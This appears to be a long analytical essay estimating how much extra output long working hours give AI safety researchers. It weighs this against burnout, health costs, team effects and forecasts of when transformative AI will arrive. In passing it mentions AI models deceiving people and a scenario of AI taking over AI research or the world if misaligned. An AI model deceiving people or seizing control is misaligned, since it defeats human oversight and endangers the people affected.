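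It is hard to tell how much of the first rise came from the long hours, because people who expected an invasion probably also worked harder in each hour, and factories may have used up parts they had in stock. In the summer of 1941, Winston Churchill said that output per head was a third higher than in the weeks after Dunkirk, when industry had worked without holidays, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *Britain's War Production* (1941). Rest may have contributed to this later recovery, but so may a year of new machines and training.

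Long hours also continued after the emergency. In July 1942, men at two-thirds of the engineering ordnance factories were still working more than 60 hours a week, and at three factories they were working as many as 70. Inman attributes this partly to pay, because workers used to overtime rates resisted shorter hours. During the war, officials tried and failed to calculate how many hours would maximize output over a long period. They could agree only that hours above a rough maximum didn't raise output and might well lower it.

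Inman also describes people who got more done by working less. Some shipwrights who moved to piece rates in 1943 became less willing to work overtime, but their output rose. One squad of riveters in London never worked overtime and averaged 5,000 rivets a week, a very high figure. People set their pace partly by how many hours they expect to work. A researcher who plans to work until ten at night may go more slowly from the morning on.

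### Lost sleep

Long hours can also reduce output by cutting into sleep. A researcher who spreads 70 hours over six days works 11 hours and 40 minutes a day. If she sleeps for eight hours, she has a little over four hours for everything else. At 90 hours over seven days, she has about three, and many people on that schedule will sleep less.

Hans Van Dongen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on how short sleep affects performance in 2003. They randomly assigned 35 healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks, and kept another 13 awake for three nights. Every two hours during the day, the volunteers took a ten-minute attention test, in which a reaction slower than half a second counted as a lapse. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a summary by a scheduling-software company, reports that after two weeks the six-hour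 group had as many lapses as people who had gone one night without sleep, and that their working memory had declined to the same level. The four-hour group did as badly as people who had missed two nights, while the eight-hour group showed no reliable decline.

The volunteers were poor judges of their own impairment. Their sleepiness ratings rose at first and then levelled off, while their test results kept getting worse. The four-hour and six-hour groups reported similar sleepiness, although the four-hour group performed much worse. A researcher who says she feels fine after two weeks of sleeping six hours a night may be right about how she feels, but her report is weak evidence of how well she is working.

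In a second experiment from the same year, which Soon also describes, Gregory Belenky and colleagues found a different pattern of decline. People who spent five or seven hours in bed each night got worse for a few days and then seemed to level off. They still hadn't returned to normal after three nights of eight hours. *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction* (Banks, Van Dongen and colleagues, 2010) likewise found that one night of ten hours in bed didn't remove all the deficits caused by five nights of four hours. So taking Sunday off may not be enough to recover from a week of short nights.

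None of these experiments measured research. They mostly tested whether people can stay alert through a dull task, and someone who fails such a test can still have a good idea. The results probably matter more for work such as reading thousands of lines of a model's output for signs of deception, where a researcher can miss a sign in a single lapse of attention.

### From factories to research

Some of the fatigue in the munitions factories came from lifting shell forgings, which a researcher doesn't have to do. She can also change tasks when she gets tired, which the women on the lathes couldn't. After eight hours of designing experiments, she may be too tired to design another but still able to label data, fix a plot or answer messages, so her extra hours can still be useful.

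But a researcher's mistakes can waste more work than a factory worker's. When a tired worker made 10% fewer fuze parts, the factory lost only those parts, whereas a tired researcher who misreads a result may spend the next month on experiments that follow from the mistake. Her experiment count for that month would still look excellent. An organisation that measures output by experiments run or code written will therefore overestimate m, and the error will be largest for exploratory work.

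How much extra research long hours produce also depends on which hours a researcher adds. If she can think hard for only about five hours a day, as Paul Graham said of his own most difficult writing and programming, staying until ten at night adds only easier work. Weekend work could add more hard thinking, but it takes away the day off that seems to have mattered so much in 1916.

A convincing study of scientists or programmers would need somebody else to set their hours and an agreed way to count their results, as in the call centre. Research usually has neither. Scientists largely choose their own hours, and a scientist whose project is going well has more reason to stay late. So if a survey finds that scientists who work longer hours publish more papers, it can't show whether the long hours caused the success or resulted from it.

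Selection makes this worse. Suppose 100 researchers try working 70 hours a week. Twenty of them thrive, with an m of 1.4, and the other eighty have an m of 0.95. After two years, most of the eighty have cut their hours or left. A visitor who asks the remaining 70-hour researchers how it is going will conclude that m is 1.4, although the average for everyone who tried it was 1.04. The higher figure is accurate for the people who stayed, but it doesn't predict how the next person to join will do.

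Something like this may have happened at the call centre. Agents in their first year slowed down much more on long days than experienced agents did. Collewet and Sauermann suggest that agents may tire less as they learn the job, or that those who tire easily may quit, but they couldn't tell how much each contributed. Nobody knows how much selection contributes among researchers either, but it could in principle explain why so many admired people work long hours, even if the hours help few of those who copy them.

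The differences between people also seem to be real. *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss* (Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues, 2004) reported evidence that lost sleep affects some people more than others, as a stable trait. If long hours work the same way, a researcher who has produced good work at 65 hours a week for three years has a reason to continue, but her record doesn't give her manager grounds to expect the same from the rest of the team.

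Nathan Lambert's October 2025 essay for Interconnects contains evidence for both sides. Lambert rowed on a championship-winning team at Cornell University, and remembers that 20 hours of training a week on top of full-time study could feel easy because he loved it. He sees many signs that core members of OpenAI's team feel the same way about their work, even on 72-hour weeks. But he also learned from sport that athletes value rest, and that mental sharpness can fade faster than physical performance without it. Lambert, who trains models, finds that his writing and his ability to spot dead ends get worse as he approaches burnout.

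These observations are compatible if enjoyment affects how long people can keep working more than how well they think. Someone who loves the work may not feel the strain that would make another person stop, so she may still be enjoying it when her judgement becomes poor. Lambert also says that people who train language models can't really know how well their process is working until they compare the result with competitors', which happens only a few times a year. Lambert noticed his own decline, but with feedback that rare, other researchers could easily miss theirs.

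His account of the job also suggests where long hours help. He says much of training a language model is a long grind to stabilise and reproduce something people already know can work, and that it is hard to do this faster. Safety teams have plenty of well-understood work like this. If a run fails at nine in the evening and an engineer knows how to restart it, staying an extra half hour saves a whole night of computing.

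### AI agents and human attention

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without supervision, can do some of this work while the researcher sleeps. Anthropic has said that Claude can work independently for seven hours on some tasks, according to TechSpot. If she gives an agent a job before she leaves at six, the result can be ready by morning, whether she works 45 hours a week or 70. Her limit is the attention she needs to choose the job, describe it properly and check the result.

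This seems to make long hours much more attractive. Suppose each overnight job takes her an hour to set up and an hour to check, and meetings and other duties leave her 20 hours of a 45-hour week for these jobs. She can handle ten. If she works 70 hours and spends all 25 extra hours on agents, she can handle 22, so m for this part of her work is 2.2, a larger increase than any munitions worker could have achieved with 25 extra hours.

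The calculation assumes that she has 22 jobs worth doing and checks the last as carefully as the first. Both assumptions are doubtful. She probably gave the agents her best ideas first. If she is tired and approves a faulty result, the next five jobs may build on the error, and she will then have to find it in work she didn't do herself.

Agents change m only if they make her late hours better or worse compared with the rest. Because m is a ratio, it stays the same if every hour of her week becomes twice as valuable. Agents could well make the late hours worse, because the tasks she used to save for when she was tired, such as fixing scripts and formatting data, are among the easiest to hand over. That leaves her with choosing what to do and checking the results, which she does best when she is fresh. And if the main benefit of being available in the evening is that she can restart failed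 runs, she can get most of it in ten minutes a day from home.

People may also mistake activity for progress. A commenter on Lambert's essay describes trying to manage six instances of Claude and three of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the hope of finishing ten tasks by lunch, and says the sense of progress is false. It is easy to stay another three hours when a task is always about to finish.

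So far, people seem to spend the time AI tools save them on more work rather than rest. An eight-month University of California study of about 200 employees found this, and workers at AI companies told the BBC much the same. According to TechSpot, their employers didn't expect less of them because of the tools, and in many cases asked them to produce more. More work doesn't always produce more output, but a leader who expects agents alone to reduce a team's hours will probably be disappointed.

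### A range for m

For well-understood engineering, a defensible range for m is 1.1 to 1.3, comparing 60 to 70 hours a week, kept up for several months, with 45. The best single guess is 1.2, based on Pencavel's estimates for the four groups. The top of the range is close to what the 43 women achieved at 60 hours, and would suit an engineer who takes a day off each week and sleeps normally. The bottom allows for fatigue that carries over from week to week and for mistakes that someone else has to find and fix.

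The range is about an eighth higher if the steady pace is 40 hours a week rather than 45, because output in the factory was proportional to hours below 49. The best guess then rises from 1.2 to 1.35. It may be higher still for the first few weeks of an emergency, as it seems to have been in 1940, but nobody measured by how much.

For exploratory research, an m of 0.9 to 1.1 is more reasonable. A researcher who works long hours reads more and runs more experiments, but she has less slack. If those effects are about equal, m is close to 1, and she is giving up her evenings without producing much more research. David Althaus, who had most of the core ideas for one article after he cut his hours, might think even 0.9 is too high. The commenter who can think about nothing but the work for weeks at a time might expect more than 1.1.

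Both ranges have a weak basis. The engineering range relies on data from a few hundred people who made shell parts in 1916, and assumes that fatigue reduces a software engineer's output about as much as it reduced theirs. The exploratory research range relies on personal accounts and an argument about the harm mistakes cause, with no measurements of research. A leader could reasonably use these ranges for a rough calculation, but should also try values well outside them.

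To estimate her own m, a researcher could work two ordinary months and two long ones, write down at the end of each what she finished and which decisions she made, and ask a colleague who doesn't know her hours to rank the four months. She shouldn't rely on whether she feels productive, since the volunteers in the sleep experiment got much the same question wrong.

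## How often long hours lead to burnout, and what it costs

The output multiplier m applies only while a researcher is still working. If she works 70 hours a week for eight months and then can't work at all for six, her output over the fourteen months depends much more on the six lost months than on whether m was 1.1 or 1.3.

The World Health Organization (WHO) lists burnout in its International Classification of Diseases as a problem of working life, not a medical condition. Its definition combines exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness, and closely follows the research of the American psychologist Christina Maslach. Her questionnaire, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, scores each of the three separately. Its term for detachment is "depersonalisation", because in jobs such as nursing, detachment often means treating patients as objects.

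If a researcher is worn out after a hard month, sleeps for most of a week and comes back curious about her results, she was tired rather than burned out. If she comes back rested but still can't see why anyone would care about the results, she may be burning out.

Depression is harder to tell apart from burnout because both cause exhaustion and poor concentration, and a person can have both. Burnout mainly affects how someone feels about their job, at least at first, while depression usually also takes the pleasure out of friends, food and hobbies. Someone who no longer enjoys anything should see a doctor rather than assume a 40-hour week will fix it.

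### Why long hours might cause burnout

Many psychologists explain burnout as a mismatch between a job's demands and the resources a person has to meet them. Demands include deadlines, difficult problems and responsibility for other people. Resources include skill, helpful colleagues, clear goals and a manager who answers questions. A researcher with enough of these resources can handle a very demanding project for years, but she can burn out on an easier one if she has no help and nobody tells her what counts as finished.

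Control over one's work also affects the risk of burnout. Suppose two researchers both work 65 hours a week. One chooses her experiments and can stop when a result disappoints her. The other tests models for a company that sets the release date and keeps moving it. The second is probably more likely to burn out because she can't slow down when she needs to.

Long hours cause harm most directly by reducing recovery, since stress does more damage when a person never gets away from it. But a researcher can leave the office at six and still not recover if they stay on alert. Spencer Greenberg, who founded the psychology website Clearer Thinking, said in a 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that watchfulness prepares a person for drastic action but is unhealthy as a permanent state. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, had heard from therapists that people working on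 existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) can end up in a constant low-level emergency, compulsively checking the news and feeling unable to slow down.

### How strongly hours predict burnout

Long hours alone are a fairly weak predictor of burnout. The meta-analysis *Occupational Risk Factors for Burnout Syndrome Among Healthcare Professionals* combined 39 studies of long working hours and found an odds ratio of 1.23. If 20% of staff on normal hours have burnout, that ratio implies about 24% among staff on long hours. The odds ratio was 1.97 for heavy workload, which would mean 33%, and 3.14 for high job demands, which would mean 44%.

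The gap between how strongly hours and demands are linked to burnout is probably smaller than it looks. Researchers usually measure demands by asking people whether their job asks too much of them, and an exhausted person is more likely to say yes. Counting hours avoids some of this problem. The 1.23 figure is also an average of quite different results.

The evidence on weekly hours is mixed even within a single profession. In *Burnout in nursing*, a review, two studies found that weekly hours didn't predict burnout, and one found that longer weeks went with more exhaustion and depersonalisation. Shifts of 12 hours or more were linked to burnout more consistently, and flexible schedules seemed to offer some protection. If the same holds for research, seven ten-hour days may be less risky than five fourteen-hour days, but the first schedule has no day off, and working without one seems to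 have reduced output in the munitions factories.

Results for doctors vary too. *Predictors of burnout among resident doctors in a Nigerian teaching hospital* links weeks of more than 50 hours to depersonalisation. It also cites Tung and colleagues, who found more burnout among physicians who worked more than 60 hours, and Zubairi and Noordin, who found no significant link between hours and burnout.

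Studies that follow people over time are more useful, since they can show whether the long hours came first. Shoman, Rousson and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Assessment of Factors Associated with Exhaustion, the Main Symptom of Burnout*, collected 65 such studies, which tested 242 predictors of exhaustion. With that many possible causes, a researcher who blames her hours for her exhaustion could easily be wrong. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession* describes a study of 2,960 workers over five years. People who worked more than 55 hours a week were 1.66 times as likely to develop symptoms of depression as those who worked 35 to 40, and 1.74 times as likely to develop symptoms of anxiety. Depression and anxiety could reduce a researcher's output as much as burnout does.

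Only one of these studies is detailed enough to calculate burnout rates at two different levels of working hours. *Prolonged Overtime Predicts Worsening Burnout Among Healthcare Workers* (Chen, Jong and colleagues, 2025) used four annual surveys of staff at a Taiwanese hospital. The researchers analysed 1,155 people who started below a threshold for high exhaustion, and recorded when each first crossed it. The overtime group appears to consist of people who had begun working more than 45 extra hours a month, for a total of roughly 50 or more hours a week.

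| Still below the threshold after | No overtime | Overtime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 83% | 65% |
| 2 years | 74% | 43% |
| 3 years | 68% | 33% |

If people cross the threshold at a constant yearly rate λ, the share still below it after t years is e^(−λt). The three-year figures then give a rate of about 0.13 a year without overtime and 0.37 with it, nearly three times as high. At a rate of 0.37, about 31% of people cross the threshold within a year.

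However, the threshold is low. The questionnaire has six questions about fatigue and exhaustion, and someone who answers "sometimes" to five of them and "seldom" to the sixth reaches it. In the first survey, 30% of the staff reached it. Most of them were presumably still doing their jobs, so these rates are far higher than the rate of burnout that stops a person from working.

It is also unclear how much of the difference the overtime caused. Chen and colleagues compared each person's last survey with the one before, so a rise in overtime and a high exhaustion score could come from the same questionnaire. An exhausted nurse may remember her hours as longer than they were, or stay late because exhaustion has slowed her down. Also, 48% of the people who joined the study in 2021 dropped out before the end. If many of them left because they were exhausted, the true rates are higher.

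In the paper's overtime group, the yearly rate at which people first crossed the burnout threshold fell from about 0.43 in the first year to 0.26 in the third, perhaps because the people most at risk crossed early. A researcher who has already worked long hours for three years without trouble may therefore face a lower risk than someone just starting. The paper concludes that burnout risk increases over time, but it bases this on the share of people who have ever crossed the threshold, which cannot fall even when the yearly rate does.

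### Heart disease and stroke

The best-known figures on the physical effects of long hours come from the WHO and the International Labour Organization (ILO). In *Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke*, Pega, Náfrádi and colleagues (2021) estimated that 488 million people worked 55 or more hours a week in 2016. They estimated that these hours caused 745,194 deaths from stroke and ischaemic heart disease (in which the heart gets too little blood), or 4.9% of all deaths from the two diseases. People who worked at least 55 hours had a 17% higher risk of dying from ischaemic heart disease and a 35% higher risk of stroke than those who worked 35 to 40.

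A young researcher's risk is very small to begin with, so these percentages add little to it. Suppose that among 100,000 healthy people aged about 30, ten have a stroke and three die of heart disease each year. These are round figures for illustration, and real rates vary by country and sex. Long hours would then add 3.5 strokes and 0.5 heart disease deaths a year, or about one extra case for every 25,000 people. The same 35% increase in stroke risk matters much more for a 60-year-old institute director. If 300 in 100,000 people of that age have a stroke each year, long hours would add about one stroke a year for every 950 people.

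The harm probably also takes years to appear. Pega and colleagues describe two likely causes. Stress hormones may damage the heart and blood vessels, and stressed people may smoke, drink, eat badly, exercise less and sleep poorly. If so, a three-month sprint probably adds much less risk than a decade of long weeks. So if transformative AI arrives in three years, heart disease will hardly affect how much a 30-year-old gets done before then. But the damage to her health still counts, because she will live with it afterwards.

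There are good reasons to doubt the exact size of these estimates. They rely on observational studies, so people who work 55 hours may differ from people who work less in ways that the analysis missed. The 35% figure for stroke comes from non-fatal strokes, but Pega and colleagues used it to estimate deaths even though they judged the evidence on fatal strokes inadequate. They also applied the same percentages to every age group because they had found no evidence that the effect varies with age, which is weaker than evidence that the effect is the same at 30 as at 60.

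However, *The effect of exposure to long working hours on ischaemic heart disease*, the review behind the 17% figure, followed a protocol that its team had published beforehand, which limited their freedom to pick convenient results. The combined studies showed essentially no increase in deaths from heart disease at 41 to 54 hours a week. For stroke, there was limited evidence of a 13% increase at 49 to 54 hours. A researcher therefore has a somewhat better health reason to work 50 hours instead of 60 than to work 40 instead of 50.

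### What people in the field report

Greenberg's team also surveyed people who work on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar problems. Clearer Thinking recruited them through an open invitation, which included people who no longer do such work. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. A later Effective Altruism Forum post about the survey gives the number of respondents as 80. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

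In the interview, Greenberg said that 59% of respondents reported some experience with burnout, 68% had trouble switching off after work, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Just over half (52%) said psychological difficulties hurt their productivity at least moderately. The median respondent picked six difficulties from a list, but very few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression.

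These figures don't show how many AI safety researchers burn out, because people who have struggled are more likely to answer a survey about struggling, and the sample includes people working on other causes. Greenberg noted that "burnout" can mean anything from a loss of motivation to feeling too stressed to function. The percentages also don't show whether people who worked longer hours burned out more, which is what anyone choosing between 40 and 65 hours a week needs to know.

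If the survey respondents had worked in the field for five years on average, and 59% had burned out at least once in that time, the rate would be about 0.18 a year. That is between the two rates from Taiwan, so the survey roughly fits the hospital data. But both the survey and the hospital data use a loose definition of burnout, so their agreement is weak evidence about more serious cases.

In August 2026, members of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about whether these problems have anything to do with AI risk. One commenter had used an AI model to find similar figures for early-career academics. In a *Nature* survey of postdocs, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, compared with 45% in Greenberg's survey. Among PhD students, 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns. The commenter suspected that people in AI safety find it flattering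 to blame their distress on the importance of their work, when long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers might explain much of it.

Another commenter replied that academia has low pay, too many PhDs and little job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If a well-funded field has rates of distress as high as academia's, something else must be causing it, and the danger from AI is an obvious candidate.

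The first commenter then questioned whether AI safety jobs are so secure. Self-described AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, by one estimate. People who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. In one group of 18 fellows from MATS, a large research training programme, 17% were unemployed five months after their extension ended. If many people in the field move from one short contract to the next, their working lives look a lot like a postdoc's.

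The first commenter's argument seems stronger, but it doesn't show that fear of AI contributes little. The surveys asked different questions of different people, so similar percentages could have different causes. A better test would compare AI safety staff in permanent jobs with those on short contracts. If the permanent staff were much less distressed, job insecurity would explain a good part of the problem. If they were just as distressed, the work itself or its hours would be more likely causes.

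### Stress leave and resignations

Several recent cases look like burnout from overwork, but in most of them people also cited other causes. The Financial Times reported on 22 September 2026 that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had gone on sick leave because of stress and were receiving counselling. The newspaper's sources blamed both tight schedules for testing models before release and alarm at how quickly AI was spreading and improving, according to SBS's *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*, a Korean account of the report.

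Cutting hours would help with the first cause but might do little for the second. A former AISI researcher described constantly wondering whether anything could stop what was happening. Someone in that state who goes home at five may keep worrying there. Another former employee, quoted in Kommersant's Russian article *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, said that believing one works on the world's most important problem can lead to a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. In that case, the fear also causes long hours, because nobody wants to be the first to leave.

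Moral distress, by contrast, comes from believing that one's work does harm, or that one can't do what one thinks is right. An employee at Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that many colleagues were resigning or taking sick leave, partly because they felt they were building something harmful. The employee mentioned the dispute in April over the US military's use of Google's models for classified work. A researcher in this position might feel no better working 30 hours a week, and might recover only by changing projects or employers.

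The newspaper counted more than a dozen senior researchers who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in two years after raising safety concerns. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February to study poetry and wrote to colleagues that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to act on one's values. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that an OpenAI researcher left the same week, citing ethical concerns. None of these people gave long hours as their reason for leaving in these accounts, so their departures can't be counted as burnout from overwork.

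Hieu Pham's case is less clear. In February, while at OpenAI, he wrote that he finally felt the existential threat from AI. He later left and returned to Vietnam, and SBS quotes him calling the decline in his mental health real and frightening. He said that building something extremely intelligent has a price, which could refer to the hours, the fear or both.

Lilian Weng, a former vice president for research and safety at OpenAI, is the clearest case of overwork, although she wasn't working at a safety organisation. When she left Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company she had co-founded, in July 2026, she wrote that she had been ill more often in the past seven months than at any other time in her life, and that the prolonged stress and workload had become unsustainable. According to Dagens PS's Swedish report *Hajpade startupen tappar medgrundare*, she had considered a narrower role but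 decided it wouldn't work.

She rejoined OpenAI within days (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). Returning to work quickly doesn't necessarily mean that she had recovered or was back to her normal output. Her wish for a more predictable job without a co-founder's duties is perhaps more informative. She concluded that she couldn't keep doing that particular job, not that she had to leave AI. If she had been running a safety project, the project would have lost her permanently even though she stayed in the industry.

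Workload didn't seem to be the only problem for the resident at the Generator programme who burned out quickly. They already found it hard to separate work from private life, and in the San Francisco Bay Area even lunches, evenings and time with housemates can revolve around AI. A programme manager with wide experience of the field suggested that burnout can be common even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the stakes make it hard to stop thinking about the work.

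To decide how many hours to work, a researcher needs to know which of these causes depend on hours. If fear causes as much burnout at 40 hours a week as at 65, it raises both λ0 and λs without changing the difference between them. She can get some idea of her own case by taking two weeks off. If she feels better after a few days, she was probably overworked. If she spends the time off reading about AI and dreads going back because of what her employer is building, she needs something other than shorter hours.

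### Rates and recovery times

The hospital rates need a large downward adjustment for researchers, because crossing the threshold is much milder than losing months of work. If four in ten people who cross it go on to lose a substantial amount of output, which is a guess, the rates of 0.13 and 0.37 fall to about 0.05 a year at a steady pace and 0.15 at extreme hours. Roughly 5% and 14% of researchers would then burn out within a year.

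Extreme hours are longer than the overtime in Taiwan, which is a reason to expect a higher rate of burnout. But researchers usually have more control over their work than nurses do and can more easily take an afternoon off, which is a reason to expect a lower rate. There is no good way to tell which difference has the larger effect.

The evidence on recovery time is even weaker. Buck Shlegeris worked about 20 hours a week instead of 37 for roughly a third of 2019 because of fatigue. If his output fell in proportion, he lost about two months of work, which is a reasonable figure for a mild case. Someone who goes on sick leave for several months and then returns part-time could easily lose a year. Six months is a plausible average for people who come back, counting a year at half output as six months lost.

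The average recovery time R becomes infinite if anyone leaves for good, so those people are easier to count separately. In Greenberg's survey, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving, but many people who consider leaving a job stay. Perhaps one in five burned-out researchers never return to safety research, but this figure is a guess.

| Quantity | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout rate at a steady pace, λ0 (per year) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
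| Burnout rate at extreme hours, λs (per year) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Work lost by those who return (months) | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Share who never return | 5% | 20% | 40% |

The low value for λs is based on the meta-analysis of 39 studies, which suggests that long hours raise the rate by only about a quarter. The high values for both rates are the unadjusted hospital figures. An organisation that keeps records of sick leave and departures, and knows why people left, should use its own figures instead.

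Researchers who never return after burning out can account for as much lost work as all those who recover. Suppose a researcher burns out two years before transformative AI arrives, with an 80% chance of losing six months of work and a 20% chance of never returning and losing all 24. Each possibility adds 4.8 months to her expected loss, for a total of 9.6 months. If she burned out ten years before, the expected loss would be 28.8 months, with 24 of those coming from the chance that she never returns.

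### What it costs the team

An organisation can replace a researcher who leaves, so it may lose less work than she does. Suppose it takes four months to hire someone equally good, who then works at half speed for six months while learning the job. The organisation loses seven months of output, plus the time colleagues spend on interviews and training.

But a new researcher won't know some of the things she knew: which experiments had failed and never appeared in a paper, which of the team's tests gave misleading results, and whom to call at a company when a model behaved strangely. The new researcher may spend weeks repeating one of those failed experiments. Kommersant points out that when experienced testers leave or are away for a long time, there is less capacity to test new models independently.

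Colleagues also have to do the missing person's work in the meantime, which is much harder on a team that already works long hours. If one person leaves a team of eight and the rest cover all her hours, a 40-hour week becomes about 46 hours for each of them, and a 60-hour week becomes almost 69. That is past the point where output in the munitions factories peaked, so the extra hours may produce nothing.

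The second team is also more likely to lose someone. At the best-guess rates, the chance that at least one of the eight burns out within a year is 33% at a steady pace and 70% at extreme hours. These figures assume that each person's risk is independent, but one person's burnout probably makes the next more likely, because everyone else has more to do. If a second person left, the remaining six would need 80 hours a week to cover everything, compared with 53 on the steady team. In practice they would drop some of the work, and a leader can make that choice much better before anyone has burned out.

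## When transformative AI might arrive, and when safety work counts most

A researcher who burns out ten years before transformative AI arrives loses about three times as much work, on average, as one who burns out two years before. She therefore needs some idea of when it will arrive to choose her hours. Most people forecast a single year, usually their median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. But two people with the same median can have good reasons to work different hours.

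Suppose two researchers both estimate that transformative AI will arrive in 2031. Each expects that a year of extreme hours would gain her three months of work if it arrives within two years, but lose her one month overall, after accounting for burnout, if it arrives later. One researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of arrival within two years, so she would lose 0.6 months on average by working the long hours. The other thinks the chance is 35%, so she would gain 0.4 months on average.

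The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point in *Broad Timelines* (2026), using a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In March 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and he left a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord also divided the forecast by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next and 37% for everything after that. Someone who planned only for the next term, because it is the most likely single term, would probably be planning for the wrong one.

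Ord thinks everyone should spread their probability for the arrival of transformative AI across a wide range of dates, because well-informed people disagree so much. His own median is 2038, and his 80% range is from three to a hundred years away.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

Forecasters disagree about dates partly because they are forecasting different things. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, uses several milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company has a superhuman AI researcher, roughly, when it would rather rely on AI alone for research than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A third milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually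 all tasks.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) reports that all of the project's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) expects a much longer wait. Its definition of AGI is demanding. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, AI has to outperform professionals in the top tenth across non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the experts' median year as 2050, on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thinks is 80% likely.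 These figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

Forecasts for general AI depend heavily on how it is defined. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032, about four years later, for the "first general AI system".

The table converts each of these forecasts into an arrival rate δ. This is the constant yearly rate, starting from the date the forecast was made, that would give the same probability of arrival by the forecast's target date.

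| Forecast | What has to arrive | Probability | δ (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 50% by 2030 | 0.17 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | 50% by October 2032 | 0.11 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific progress | 50% by 2038 | 0.06 |
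| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI, on the panel's definition | about 40% by 2050 | 0.02 |

A constant rate is only a rough fit. With Kokotajlo's median of four years, it would leave about a 1% chance of a wait longer than 25 years, while he gave 10%. A calculation that uses a constant rate therefore gives too little weight to a very long wait, when burnout does the most harm.

Ord's milestone is the closest to transformative AI. The others could arrive some years earlier, because an AI that does brilliant research still needs time to change the economy. But a safety researcher may care more about the earlier milestones. If an AI company hands its research over to AI systems in 2027, she will want the important safety work finished by then.

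The companies' own dates are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, but a target doesn't include a probability. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI could arrive within two to three years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he has also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

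Some forecasts don't define what they are predicting. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027", and Lee asks how anyone will score it. Benaich does score his own predictions every year. He counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

### How far the forecasts have moved

Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others, recalls that Kokotajlo's median was close to the scenario's dates when they began writing. It then moved later. By the end of 2025, his median for an automated coder alone was late 2029, and in April 2026 he brought it forward to mid-2028. In August, he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later, he and his colleagues thought it would probably come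 in 2027.

A researcher who reset her hours after each of these updates would have worked long weeks in 2024, cut back in 2025 and returned to long weeks in the spring of 2026. Hassabis's estimates only moved earlier, but by a similar amount. He said five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026, before his October estimate of 2028 or 2029. Outlets report different figures for some of his earlier estimates.

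The November update rests mainly on a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then extrapolated the trend in several ways, and most of their simple models gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

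The case for 2027 relies heavily on one estimate about one company. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is 1.3, AI accounts for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, and the case for 2027 is much weaker. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that these would change the main conclusions.

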